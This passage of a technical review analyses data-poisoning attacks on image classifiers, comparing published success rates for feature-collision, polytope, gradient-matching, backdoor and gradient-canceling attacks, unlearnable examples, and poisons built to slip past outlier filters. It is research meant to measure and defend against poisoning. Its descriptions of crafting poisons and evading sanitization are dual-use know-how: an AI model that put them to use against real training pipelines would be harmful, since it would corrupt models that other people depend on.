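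The filter finds the poisons, but removing them may not explain all of the drop in the attack's success rate. A competing filter found only 19 of the 500 poisons on average and removed about 205 pictures in total, yet the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Test accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, which is a large loss for removing 0.4% of the data. The defended networks probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, such as their training procedure. Training a network by the defended procedure without removing any pictures would show how much of the drop in attack success comes from the filter.

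## The same attacks tested with fixed and with learned features

Success rates from separate papers can't show how an attack performs when the victim also trains the features, because the papers used different networks, numbers of poisons and targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2021) tested six attacks under the same rules, five with both fixed and learned features and one only on networks trained from scratch. All the attacks used the same randomly drawn targets and base images, and could change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels.

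In the first protocol, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The victim then trains a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which the attacker has altered. The attacker crafts the poisoned images using a ResNet-18. The victim's extractor is either that same ResNet-18 or one with a different architecture (VGG11 or MobileNetV2) that the attacker has never seen.

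In the second protocol, the victim trains a whole network from random weights on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of which the attacker has altered. The score is an average over the same three architectures, with 100 trials for each.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fixed features, known extractor | Fixed features, unknown extractor | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
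| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The three attacks that position poisons in feature space almost always failed against networks trained from scratch, with four, two and seven successes in 300 runs each. Some of those successes may have nothing to do with the poison. A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give a random target the attacker's label about 0.6% of the time, or roughly twice in 300 runs. Feature collision and convex polytope may therefore have had no effect.

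With fixed features the clean model is less accurate, at 75% to 80% depending on the extractor, so the same calculation gives a chance rate of 2% to 3%. This barely affects a score of 85%, but it could account for a third of a score of 7%. The low scores are also uncertain because the paper reports different figures in two places. For feature collision with a known and an unknown extractor, the main results give 22% and 7%, while the appendix gives 16% and 3.5%.

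Gradient matching averages 26% across three networks: 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. It is the strongest attack on learned features, but Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test it with fixed features because its inventors hadn't.

The remaining two attacks were backdoors, and neither succeeded more than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 in any setting. One of them, the clean-label backdoor, adds noise that makes the base images hard to recognise, so that the network relies on a small patch instead. It was designed for training from scratch, and it succeeded 86% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated its original setup. In the benchmark it succeeded 1% of the time, although the victim still trained from scratch. Halving the permitted pixel change alone cut its success rate to 10%, and separately, normalizing the images and randomly cropping and flipping them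 cut it to 1%. An attack's success rate can therefore drop sharply between two experiments even when both train the features.

### How much of the gap comes from the features

Both CIFAR-10 protocols poison 1% of the training set but also differ in the number of poisons, dataset size and what the attacker knows.

The attacker's knowledge matters most for bullseye polytope. With fixed features, its success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% when the victim uses an extractor that the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker also can't know the final weights when the victim trains from scratch, so the unknown-extractor column is the closer comparison. Using that column, the gap between fixed and learned features is about 6 percentage points instead of 83. The match isn't exact, because the unknown extractors always have a different architecture from the attacker's, while one of the three networks trained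 from scratch is a ResNet-18 like the attacker's.

Dataset size matters more for convex polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the fixed-feature test with a known extractor on datasets of different sizes, always poisoning 1% of the images. Convex polytope succeeded 33% of the time with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, but only 4% of the time with 500 among 50,000, the numbers used in the from-scratch protocol. Most of its apparent drop in success under training from scratch therefore also occurs with fixed features.

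Feature collision gives better evidence that training the features matters. It still succeeded 18% of the time with 500 poisons and fixed features, but in none of 100 runs on ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The difference must come from training the features, from the attacker not knowing the final weights, or from the choice of targets, because dataset size and the number of poisons can't explain it. A random target is easier to attack in the fixed-feature protocol, where the clean model is less accurate and more test images lie near a boundary between classes.

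An experiment to isolate the effect of fixed versus learned features would vary only which layers the victim trains. The experimenter would pretrain several ResNet-18 extractors on CIFAR-100 from different random seeds and give the attacker access to only some of them. Each victim would start from an extractor the attacker hadn't seen and train on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 500 poisons. One group of victims would train only the head, and the other would train every layer. Both groups would use the same training schedule, image augmentation and targets, which would be images that clean models of both kinds classify correctly.

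Using the effect $\Delta(x_t)$ defined earlier, the quantity of interest is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Delta_{\text{head}}(x_t) - \Delta_{\text{all}}(x_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of targets. Each $\Delta$ already subtracts the clean model's chance of giving the attacker's label, so the result measures how much protection the victim gains by updating the features. A third group, trained from random weights, would show whether the pretrained starting point matters. Repeating the test with extractors that the attacker has seen would measure the value of that knowledge.

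The attacker should craft separate poisons for each group, using the best available method for that group. Otherwise the experiment would show only that an attack designed for fixed features works best on fixed features, which is little evidence of how safe the other victims are. The amount of computation would be manageable. With 100 targets, three groups and eight seeds, the experiment needs 2,400 poisoned training runs for each method. If the attacker replaces images instead of adding them, all the targets can share 24 clean models.

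### The exception on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) against VGG16 networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching, which was designed for that setting, succeeded in 8 of 25 (32%). There were too few trials to conclude that bullseye polytope is better, but 44% is far above chance. A clean network misclassifies about 41% of test images, with the errors spread over 199 wrong labels, so it would give the attacker's label about 0.2% of the time.

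This result shows that attacks based on feature positions can succeed even when the victim trains the features, and that fixed features are not always easier to attack. Bullseye polytope succeeded only 10.5% of the time on TinyImageNet against a fixed extractor whose architecture the attacker did not know. The victims trained from scratch had the same architecture that the attacker used to craft the poisons, which may have helped the attack more than training the features hurt it.

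Other papers have since found the same exception. In 2026, Han and colleagues attacked VGG-16 networks trained from scratch, using the same number of poisons and the same pixel limit, and bullseye polytope succeeded in 6 of 20 trials. Xu and colleagues had higher success rates with a fifth as many poisons.

The cause is less clear. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the 250 poisons make up half of one class, while the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 make up a tenth of one. This difference isn't a sufficient explanation, because Xu and colleagues poisoned only a tenth of a class on TinyImageNet and the attack still worked. The VGG design isn't sufficient either, because bullseye polytope succeeded just 1% of the time on VGG11 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

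Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the networks had learned too little, but this can't always be because training stopped too early. On clean TinyImageNet data, the VGG16 networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues classified 99.98% of their training images correctly, but only 58.7% of test images, so they hadn't learned features that work well on new images. Even after long training, such features may only weakly associate an unaltered target with its own class. One way to test this would be to train on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class and see whether bullseye polytope starts to work.

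### Pretraining and retraining on the same images

Many early tests of "transfer learning" reused the pretraining data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, the network first learned from the clean training set and then trained on the same images again with the poisons added. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to letting an attacker change the training set only for the last few epochs. That could happen if a company regularly retrains a model on a growing collection of images, but it doesn't happen when someone downloads a pretrained network and applies it to new data.

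Reusing the clean images from the first training run can make the attack easier. By the end of that run, the network fits them almost perfectly, so their losses are close to zero and they contribute little to the gradient when training resumes. The poisons are new and have large losses, so at first they can account for most of the change in the weights. If the victim instead trains a new head on new images, the clean images also start with large losses, so the poisons account for less of the early change.

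Schwarzschild and colleagues say the original convex polytope test has the same problem, and their recreation of it drew the head's training images from the pretraining set. The original experiment by Zhu and colleagues separated the two training sets slightly better, since the extractor and the head learned from different images of the same ten classes.

In the dog and fish experiments, the pictures and Inception's pretraining data both came from ImageNet, so at least the classes overlap. Koh and Liang don't say whether Inception had already been trained on any of the training pictures or the test pictures that later became targets. Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task, so the same uncertainty applies to their 100% success rate.

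That uncertainty matters less here than in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The head started from random weights, so the clean pictures had large losses at first and the poison had no initial advantage. The weight-counting argument also holds regardless of what Inception was trained on. But overlapping pictures could have made dogs and fish unusually easy to separate in feature space, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a subject absent from Inception's training data.

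To test pretraining on separate data, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18 feature extractors on CIFAR-100 and attacked models that used them for CIFAR-10. Compared with the recreated original setups, success rates fell from 92% to 16% for feature collision and from 86% to 2% for the clean-label backdoor. They fell from 69% to 25% for the hidden trigger backdoor, which gives poisons features close to those of pictures carrying the trigger. The success rate of convex polytope rose from 88% to 100%.

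Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but their test changed more than the data. The original tests of feature collision and the hidden trigger attack used variants of AlexNet, and those of the clean-label backdoor used networks trained from scratch. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched the victim to ResNet-18 but kept the overlap in the data, feature collision succeeded only 4% of the time and the hidden trigger 18%. With separate data, the rates were higher, at 16% and 25%, though the second rise could be chance. The first comparison is also rough, because the 4% test trained every layer and the 16% test may have trained only the head. Still, most of the drop for these two attacks seems to come from the change of network, and convex polytope, which used a ResNet-18 throughout, did better on separate data.

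### Other changes to the setup

The table shows how other changes to the original setups of two attacks affected their success rates. The original feature collision setup used 50 watermarked poisons and a small AlexNet, with all layers trained on the poisoned data. The original convex polytope setup used five poisons and a ResNet-18, with only the head trained.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
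|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation in pretraining, with Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation in pretraining, with SGD | 51% | 12% |
| No pixel changes by more than 8 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Victim has a different architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

**Augmentation** means randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a standard way to improve accuracy. It made both attacks much weaker, although the tests also normalized the pixel values, unlike the original setup. These changes applied to pretraining, so the attacks targeted different features from the start. An extractor that has learned to ignore small shifts may also be less sensitive to the faint patterns that poisons rely on.

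The original tests used networks pretrained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Most people who train image networks instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this for convex polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% (their main text gives 19% instead of 12%), but not for feature collision, whose success rate rose from 42% to 51%, a change that could be chance. They changed the optimizer only in networks that also used augmentation, so the effect of SGD alone remains unknown.

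The flipped targets test whether an attack would work on a physical object, which rarely looks exactly as it did in the attacker's photograph. Schwarzschild and colleagues use them in place of new photographs of the same object, which CIFAR-10 doesn't provide. Flipping an image changes its pixels a lot, even though it looks much the same to a person. Convex polytope kept almost half of its success on the flipped targets, while feature collision lost nearly all of it.

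Both attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture, but crafting poisons on several networks at once can partly compensate. In the fixed-feature benchmark with 250 poisons, feature collision crafted on one network succeeded 93% of the time against that network and 17% against unfamiliar ones. Crafting on several networks lowered the first figure to 79% and raised the second to 69%. However, the dataset has only 250 images per class, so this very large budget meant altering every image of the base class.

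Success was much lower when less of the base class was poisoned. Feature collision on the known extractor succeeded 22% of the time with 25 poisons, 23% with 50 and 59% with 100. Convex polytope gained less from extra poisons, reaching 49% with 250. Feature collision's rise from 22% to 93% is clearly large, although Schwarzschild and colleagues say that adding poisons almost always increases success only slightly.

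Even 25 poisons may be more than most attackers could place. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). The benchmark's 25 poisons are 10% of their class, so placing them is roughly equivalent to controlling one of the largest sources.

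### Dataset size at a constant percentage

Attack success rates changed with dataset size even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. In the original setups, convex polytope succeeded in every trial with five poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%. Two researchers with datasets of different sizes could therefore report the same poisoned share and rank the attacks in opposite orders.

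The clean-label backdoor changed even more. Its success rate stayed below 10% until the attacker had 200 poisons, then rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. A network trained from scratch probably needs many examples of the trigger before it learns to rely on it, so the number of poisons matters as well as their share of the training data.

These trends also depended on the setup. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with the benchmark's fixed CIFAR-100 features, feature collision varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend, and the clean-label backdoor never exceeded 5%. Convex polytope peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and then declined. One possible reason for the decline, not tested here, is that a larger dataset puts more correctly labelled images near the target, which tends to lie only just inside the region that the poisons surround. The results show that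 multiplying both the poisons and the clean data by ten can make an attack stronger or weaker, or leave it about as strong as before.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Han and colleagues reran the benchmark's main attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. When the attacker knew the feature extractor and could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, bullseye polytope succeeded on all 20 targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues had used the same number of poisons and the same pixel limit against ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and it succeeded in only 3% of runs. This is the closest available comparison for bullseye polytope. The number of poisons can't explain the gap, but the attacker's knowledge could, since the attacker had the exact extractor in the first case and no access to the final weights in the second.

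Han and colleagues' fixed-feature networks may also have the overlap problem. The networks classified about 94.6% of clean test images correctly, whereas a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached about 80% with a head trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. A larger training set for the head would narrow that difference, but 94.6% is very close to the 95% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 trained entirely on CIFAR-10, so the extractor had probably learned from CIFAR-10 before the poisons were added.

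Success rates for gradient matching vary widely even when the victim always trains from scratch on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 45% on ResNet-18, while Han and colleagues had 15 successes in 20 trials with the same architecture, number of poisons and pixel limit. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), which tests a statistical method for finding poison, reports a success rate of 35% over 100 attacks. The spread between these reruns is wider than many of the differences that papers report between competing attacks, so a new attack needs to be compared with older ones rerun on the same code rather than with their published success rates.

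## Attacks that lower overall accuracy

A targeted attack has to change the model's prediction for one test image, and with fixed features the attacker can compute in advance where that image lies in feature space. Lowering overall accuracy requires changing the predictions for thousands of test images at once. Fixed features still simplify the calculation, because the attacker only has to predict how a linear head will train. But the solution may require feature vectors that no ordinary-looking picture produces, so an attacker who knows exactly which features would ruin the head may still do little damage with actual pictures.

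### Gradient canceling

Finding good poisons is hard mainly because they affect accuracy only through the victim's training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) splits the problem into two easier ones for linear classifiers. The attacker first chooses "decoy parameters", which classify test data badly, and then looks for poisons that would make training produce those parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) refines this approach, which it calls gradient canceling, and extends it to deep networks.

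To get decoy parameters, they change the clean model's weights directly, without any poison, in the direction that most increases the loss. On MNIST, this can cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 92% to 21%. An attacker with access to the victim's weights could stop there, but a poisoner has to make the victim's own training produce the decoy parameters.

Write $\hat\theta$ for the decoy parameters. If training settles at $\hat\theta$, the total gradient there must be zero:

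$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla \ell(x,y;\hat\theta) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla \ell(x,y;\hat\theta) = 0.$$

The first sum is a constant vector, $G_c$, because the clean data and $\hat\theta$ don't change during the attack. The attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels by gradient descent until their gradients cancel it:

$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{2}\Big\| G_c + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla \ell(x,y;\hat\theta) \Big\|^2.$$

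Gradient canceling lets the attacker craft poisons without retraining the victim's model. The poisons' gradients must have the right direction and length at the parameters the attacker wants the victim to end up with. Gradient matching also works on the poisons' gradients, but it usually matches only their direction, and it does so at the clean model's parameters.

A zero gradient at $\hat\theta$ doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because a deep network's loss has many points with zero gradient, and some aren't minima. A head trained on fixed features with a penalty on large weights has only one such point, so a zero gradient is a much stronger guarantee there, provided the attacker includes the penalty's gradient in the sum. The attacker also has fewer gradient entries to make zero. A ten-class head on ResNet-18 has 5,130 parameters, so 5,130 entries must be zero. If the victim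 trains every layer, the extractor adds about 11 million more.

### Parameters out of reach

Some decoy parameters are impossible to reach with a small budget, however strange the poisons. Take logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$, and let $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is large when the model confidently gives an example its own label. The component of one example's gradient along $w$ is

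$$w\cdot\nabla \ell(x,y;w) = -\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The fraction $m/(1+e^m)$ never exceeds about 0.278, even for a poison with enormous pixel values. If the model fits the poison confidently, the poison's gradient is close to zero, and if the model misclassifies it, the gradient has the opposite sign.

Now let $c$ be the average of $w\cdot\nabla\ell$ over the clean data, and let the attacker add $\epsilon$ poisons per clean example. If $c$ is positive, the poisons can cancel it only if $0.278\,\epsilon \ge c$, so the attacker needs

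$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{c}{0.278}.$$

Computing $\tau$ requires only the clean data and the decoy. Below it, no set of poisons produces $w$.

Lu, Kamath and Yu give an example with three training points on a line. The points at 1 and −1 have the label "+" and the point at 0 has the label "−". By symmetry, the best model ignores the position and gives every point a probability of 2/3 for "+". Suppose the attacker wants a model that gives 4/5 instead. The formula gives $\tau \approx 0.67$, or two poisons for three clean points. We can check this by counting. With two extra "+" points at 0, four of the five labels are "+", so the probability is 4/5. One poison isn't enough, wherever the attacker puts it.

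In this example, the clean model and the decoy both label every point "+" and differ only in confidence. A decoy can therefore require more poisoned points without being more harmful, and an attacker can use fewer by choosing a less confident decoy. On MNIST, halving all the weights of the logistic regression decoy left its labels unchanged but lowered $\tau$ from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, this increased the drop in accuracy from about 23 to 44 percentage points.

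The threshold therefore limits which parameters an attacker can produce, but it does not necessarily limit the damage. With the original decoy, for which $\tau$ was 1.15, 10% poison already lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 64 points, while the decoy itself would have lowered it by 71. The $\tau$ values quoted here come from the two-class formula, and the proven minimum for ten classes is only about a quarter as large. Models trained with squared error have no such threshold if the attacker can use arbitrarily large inputs or labels, because a single poison's gradient can then be arbitrarily large.

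The same argument holds for a head trained on fixed features, with $f(x)$ in place of $x$. If the victim also trains the feature extractor, meeting the threshold is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the poisons must also cancel the extractor's gradients.

Gradient canceling nevertheless worked on networks trained from scratch. With 3% poison, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, from 94.95%. Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 6.01 points. Overwriting the weights with the decoy would have lowered it by 21.69 points, so gradient canceling achieved nearly two-thirds of that drop. These poisons were added to the clean data, but replacing clean images instead changed the result on MNIST by at most a quarter of a point.

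### Harmful features and plausible pictures

In 2024, Lu and colleagues applied gradient canceling to a head on fixed features from pretrained extractors. The attacker knew the extractor, the training data and the training procedure, and added 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each poison kept the label of its base example. The two extractors, both pretrained without labels, were a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves and a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

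The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The clean heads reached 89.71% and 93.03%.

| Attack with 3% poison | Features from CIFAR-10 | Features from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the head with the decoy (no poison) | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Gradient canceling, no limits on the pictures | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling, pictures kept close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Poisoned feature vectors inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
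| Three-stage attack, tight limit | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Three-stage attack, looser limit | 12.44 | 33.45 |

Without limits, the attack did most of the damage that overwriting the head would do. Its poisoned images were pure noise, with pixel values about 100 times larger than normal for the CIFAR-10 extractor and 290 times larger for the ImageNet one, too large for an ordinary image file to store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the normal range and penalized moving away from the base example, the damage almost disappeared. Even with as many poisons as clean images, the limited attack lowered accuracy by only 14 to 17 points.

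To make the limited problem easier to solve, they broke it into three stages. First, the attacker computes a decoy for the head. Second, the attacker runs gradient canceling on feature vectors, as if they could be added to the training set directly, without pictures. This stage worked almost perfectly, and the vectors it found were only slightly larger than normal ones. Third, for each harmful vector $z$, the attacker looks for a plausible picture with nearly those features, using the feature collision objective with $z$ in place of the target's features. The base is the training image whose features are closest to $z$.

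Nearly all the damage was lost in the third stage, partly because this attack differs from a targeted one in the features it needs. In a collision, the attacker wants the features of the target, which is a real photograph, so at least one natural picture has them. A feature vector calculated from gradients may not match any natural picture. Koh and Liang's experiment showed that small changes in pixels can produce large changes in features, but these changes may not be in the direction the attacker needs.

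A second reason may be that each poison takes the label of its new base example, which can differ from the label for which the attacker computed $z$. When the labels differ, the poison's gradient no longer cancels what it was supposed to cancel, even if the image matches $z$ exactly. Searching for base examples only within the original label would separate the two effects.

Most of the three-stage attack's large apparent advantage on ImageNet features came from pictures that a simple check would catch. With the tight limit, 181 of the 1,500 poisons (12%) had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them cut the damage from 21.53 to 7.21 points. With the looser limit, 274 did (18%), and removing them cut the damage from 33.45 to 6.65 points. The looser limit therefore did not help the attacker once the victim had filtered the data.

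Lu and colleagues conclude that transferring features to a new dataset makes the head easier to poison. Without the outliers, the evidence is weak: the three-stage attack lowered accuracy by 7.21 points with transfer and 6.30 without, and limited gradient canceling lowered it by 4.40 points with transfer and 2.50 without. The extractors also differed in more than their pretraining data. The ImageNet network was larger, produced four times as many features and took images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and any of these differences could have helped the attacker.

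Tests with other extractors and tasks, again at 3% poison, gave similar results. Losses are in percentage points. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and PatchCamelyon is a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, with or without cancer.

| Extractor and task | Clean accuracy | Gradient canceling, no limits | Gradient canceling, with limits | Three-stage, outliers removed |
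|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The tissue images were clearly the most vulnerable. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because they look so unlike those in ImageNet, but the task also had only two classes and 5,000 training images, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

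### Do the limits matter less when every layer trains?

Lu and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones for networks whose layers all train. Keeping the poisons realistic reduced the attack's effect by 27 points with fixed CIFAR-10 features (from 29.54 to 2.50), but they report a reduction of only about 10 points when the victim trained the whole model. They take this to confirm that realistic poisons are much harder to construct for a fixed extractor.

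The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Lu, Kamath and Yu tabulate results with and without limits only for MNIST, where clipping cut the accuracy loss from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 3.25 for a fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for a convolutional one. With clipping, the only loss near 10 points is for logistic regression, which has no learned features. The limits also differed, because the MNIST experiments clipped the pixels but didn't penalize distance from the base example.

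It is fairer to compare the proportion of its effect that each attack kept, since an attack that lowers accuracy by only 6 points can't lose 27 points of effect. On MNIST, the clipped attacks kept between half and three-fifths of their effect. With fixed pretrained features, the limited attack kept about a tenth. This is consistent with the original claim. The logistic regression result also fits the explanation, because that model's features are the pixels themselves and don't need to be turned back into a picture. Lu and colleagues also note that gradient canceling against a fully trained CIFAR-10 network left its pictures recognisable without any explicit limit, while against a fixed extractor it produced noise.

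Still, nobody has directly compared training only the head of a ResNet-18 with training every layer, on CIFAR-10 and under the same limits. The three-stage attack reached 6.30 points with pictures in the normal pixel range, so the 2.50-point figure partly reflects a poor search, and a better one might find more.

### Poisons that survive outlier removal

A victim who removes outliers will catch a picture with pixel values far outside the normal range, but an attacker who expects the filter can plan for it. Koh and colleagues designed attacks on linear classifiers to get past five filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of every class before training. The filters look for examples that

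- are far from the centre of their class,
- are far from it along the line joining the two class centres,
- have a high loss,
- don't fit the main directions in which the data vary, or
- are far from their nearest neighbours.

The attacker defeats the last three filters mainly by putting many poisons in nearly the same place. The poisons are then one another's neighbours, and the classifier is strongly pushed to fit them, which keeps their loss low. Concentrating the poisons needn't make the attack less efficient. For logistic regression and support vector machines with two classes, Koh and colleagues prove that copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can produce any parameters that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof allows fractional copies and assumes that the filter accepts a fixed convex region. The filters based on class centres are harder to evade, because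 3% poison can't move a centre much, so the attacker searches for the most harmful points inside the region they accept.

With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, whichever of the data filters the victim used. Both classifiers used word counts. An attack on a classifier that used raw pixels to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 barely changed its error.

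Only one of the datasets, Koh and Liang's dog and fish task, used features from a pretrained network (Inception). An attack based on influence functions raised the error on this task from about 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3% poison. But the attack placed the poisons directly in feature space and let them take any values, so it didn't require finding images that matched those features. It is equivalent to the second stage of the attack by Lu and colleagues. An attacker who had to supply real photographs would have fewer options. The result shows that poisoned features can get past outlier filters, but not that anyone could carry out the attack.

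Outlier filters and limits on the poisons' pixel values prevent some of the same damage. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, against the gradient canceling attack on MNIST. For logistic regression with 3% poison, Sever cut the accuracy loss from about 23 points to 13 when the poisons were unclipped, but only from 11.28 to 9.66 when they were clipped to the normal pixel range. Clipping had already prevented most of the damage that Sever would have removed.

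### Unlearnable examples

All the attacks described so far leave most of the training set clean. **Unlearnable examples** are training images that have all been changed slightly so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary images. The "attacker" may be someone who wants to publish photographs without letting others train models on them.

The best-known method, error-minimizing noise, chooses a change $\delta_i$ for each image to make training as easy as possible:

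$$\min_\theta \; \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta), \qquad \text{no pixel changing by more than } \varepsilon.$$

An attacker can lower a model's test accuracy by adding noise to the training images that lowers the training loss. If the noise alone predicts the label, the network can fit the training set by detecting the noise, without learning much about what a dog looks like. The test images have no noise, so the network fails on them. The attacker and the training procedure both minimize the same loss, which makes this problem much easier to solve than the attacker's usual one.

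Lu and colleagues tested the method with each of the three ways to train. The table shows test accuracy after training on clean images and on altered images.

| Victim's training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Head on fixed features | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

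In the last two rows, the ResNet-18 was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first row has no pretraining, and its figures come from the original paper on error-minimizing noise. The noise lowered accuracy by about 75 points when the model was trained from scratch, and by 26 to 29 points when all layers were trained from pretrained weights. With fixed features, the drop was less than 8 points, even though the attacker had made the noise for that feature extractor and could alter every image.

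A fixed extractor can't learn to detect the noise, so the head can use the noise only to the extent that it already changes the features. The noise may lower the loss most easily by making each picture's features more typical of its own class. A head trained on dog pictures with exaggerated features should still recognise ordinary dogs. Freezing the extractor gave the victim the highest accuracy on the altered data, but lowered accuracy on clean data by two to six points.

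*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this protection to the network's early layers. The study froze different pairs of the four blocks of layers in a pretrained ResNet-18. A network trained from scratch on error-minimizing noise reached 18.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one with its first two blocks frozen reached 64.93%. For noise that follows a repeating mathematical pattern, freezing the first two blocks raised accuracy from 13.91% to 79.27%, but freezing the last two gave only 12.41%. Fixing only the later features may therefore give the victim no protection.

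Wang and colleagues attribute this to the early layers' weak response to fine detail, where the noise is relatively strong. Those layers learned from natural photographs, which have most of their energy in broad, smooth variations. In the first blocks of the frozen network, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so later layers received almost nothing from which to learn the shortcut.

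An attacker who knows the victim's pretrained weights can lower accuracy further. When Wang and colleagues crafted the noise on the same ImageNet weights the victim would use, accuracy with the first two blocks frozen fell to 28%. With other pretrained weights, it stayed at 45% or above. They dismiss the first case because attackers never know the weights in practice, but that claim seems too strong when many victims use public ImageNet networks.

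Noise can also defeat pretraining when the victim updates every layer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, first confirmed that older methods work poorly in this case. A ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights reached 84.10% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 and 61.82% when trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise. With the same type of noise, a network trained from scratch reached only 16.42%. Another method reduced accuracy to 10.67% for networks trained from scratch but left the pretrained one at 82.72%. Crafting error-minimizing noise on a pretrained network lowered the pretrained victim's accuracy only slightly further, to 59.84%.

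Their own method, BAIT, gives each class its own noise, strong enough to override the picture. The attacker alternates between training a pretrained network on the altered images with their true labels and adjusting the noise so that, for example, the network labels a frog with "ship" noise as a ship. When a victim later trains on ships with ship noise, the noise is a stronger signal for the label than the ships themselves. This reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Noise crafted on ImageNet weights also worked on networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 (20.58%) or on photographs of house numbers (9.75%). Strong image compression restored accuracy to 68%, though it also lowered accuracy on clean data to 74%.

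BAIT shows that pretrained weights alone don't protect a victim who then trains all of them. Li and colleagues ran these tests on fully trainable networks, so the tests don't show whether the noise would also work against a fixed feature extractor.

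## When the pretraining data is poisoned

In all the attacks on fixed features described so far, the attacker could poison the victim's own photographs but not the millions of pictures used to train the extractor. Those pictures often come from the web, where anyone can publish, so they may be easier to poison than a company's private collection.

### Four combinations

Pretraining and downstream training can each use clean or poisoned data, which gives four possible models. In the subscripts below, the first letter refers to the pretraining data and the second to the downstream data.

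| Model | Pretraining data | Downstream data | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_{cc}$ | clean | clean | nothing |
| $\theta_{cp}$ | clean | poisoned | some of the victim's own data |
| $\theta_{pc}$ | poisoned | clean | some of the data behind the features |
| $\theta_{pp}$ | poisoned | poisoned | some of both |

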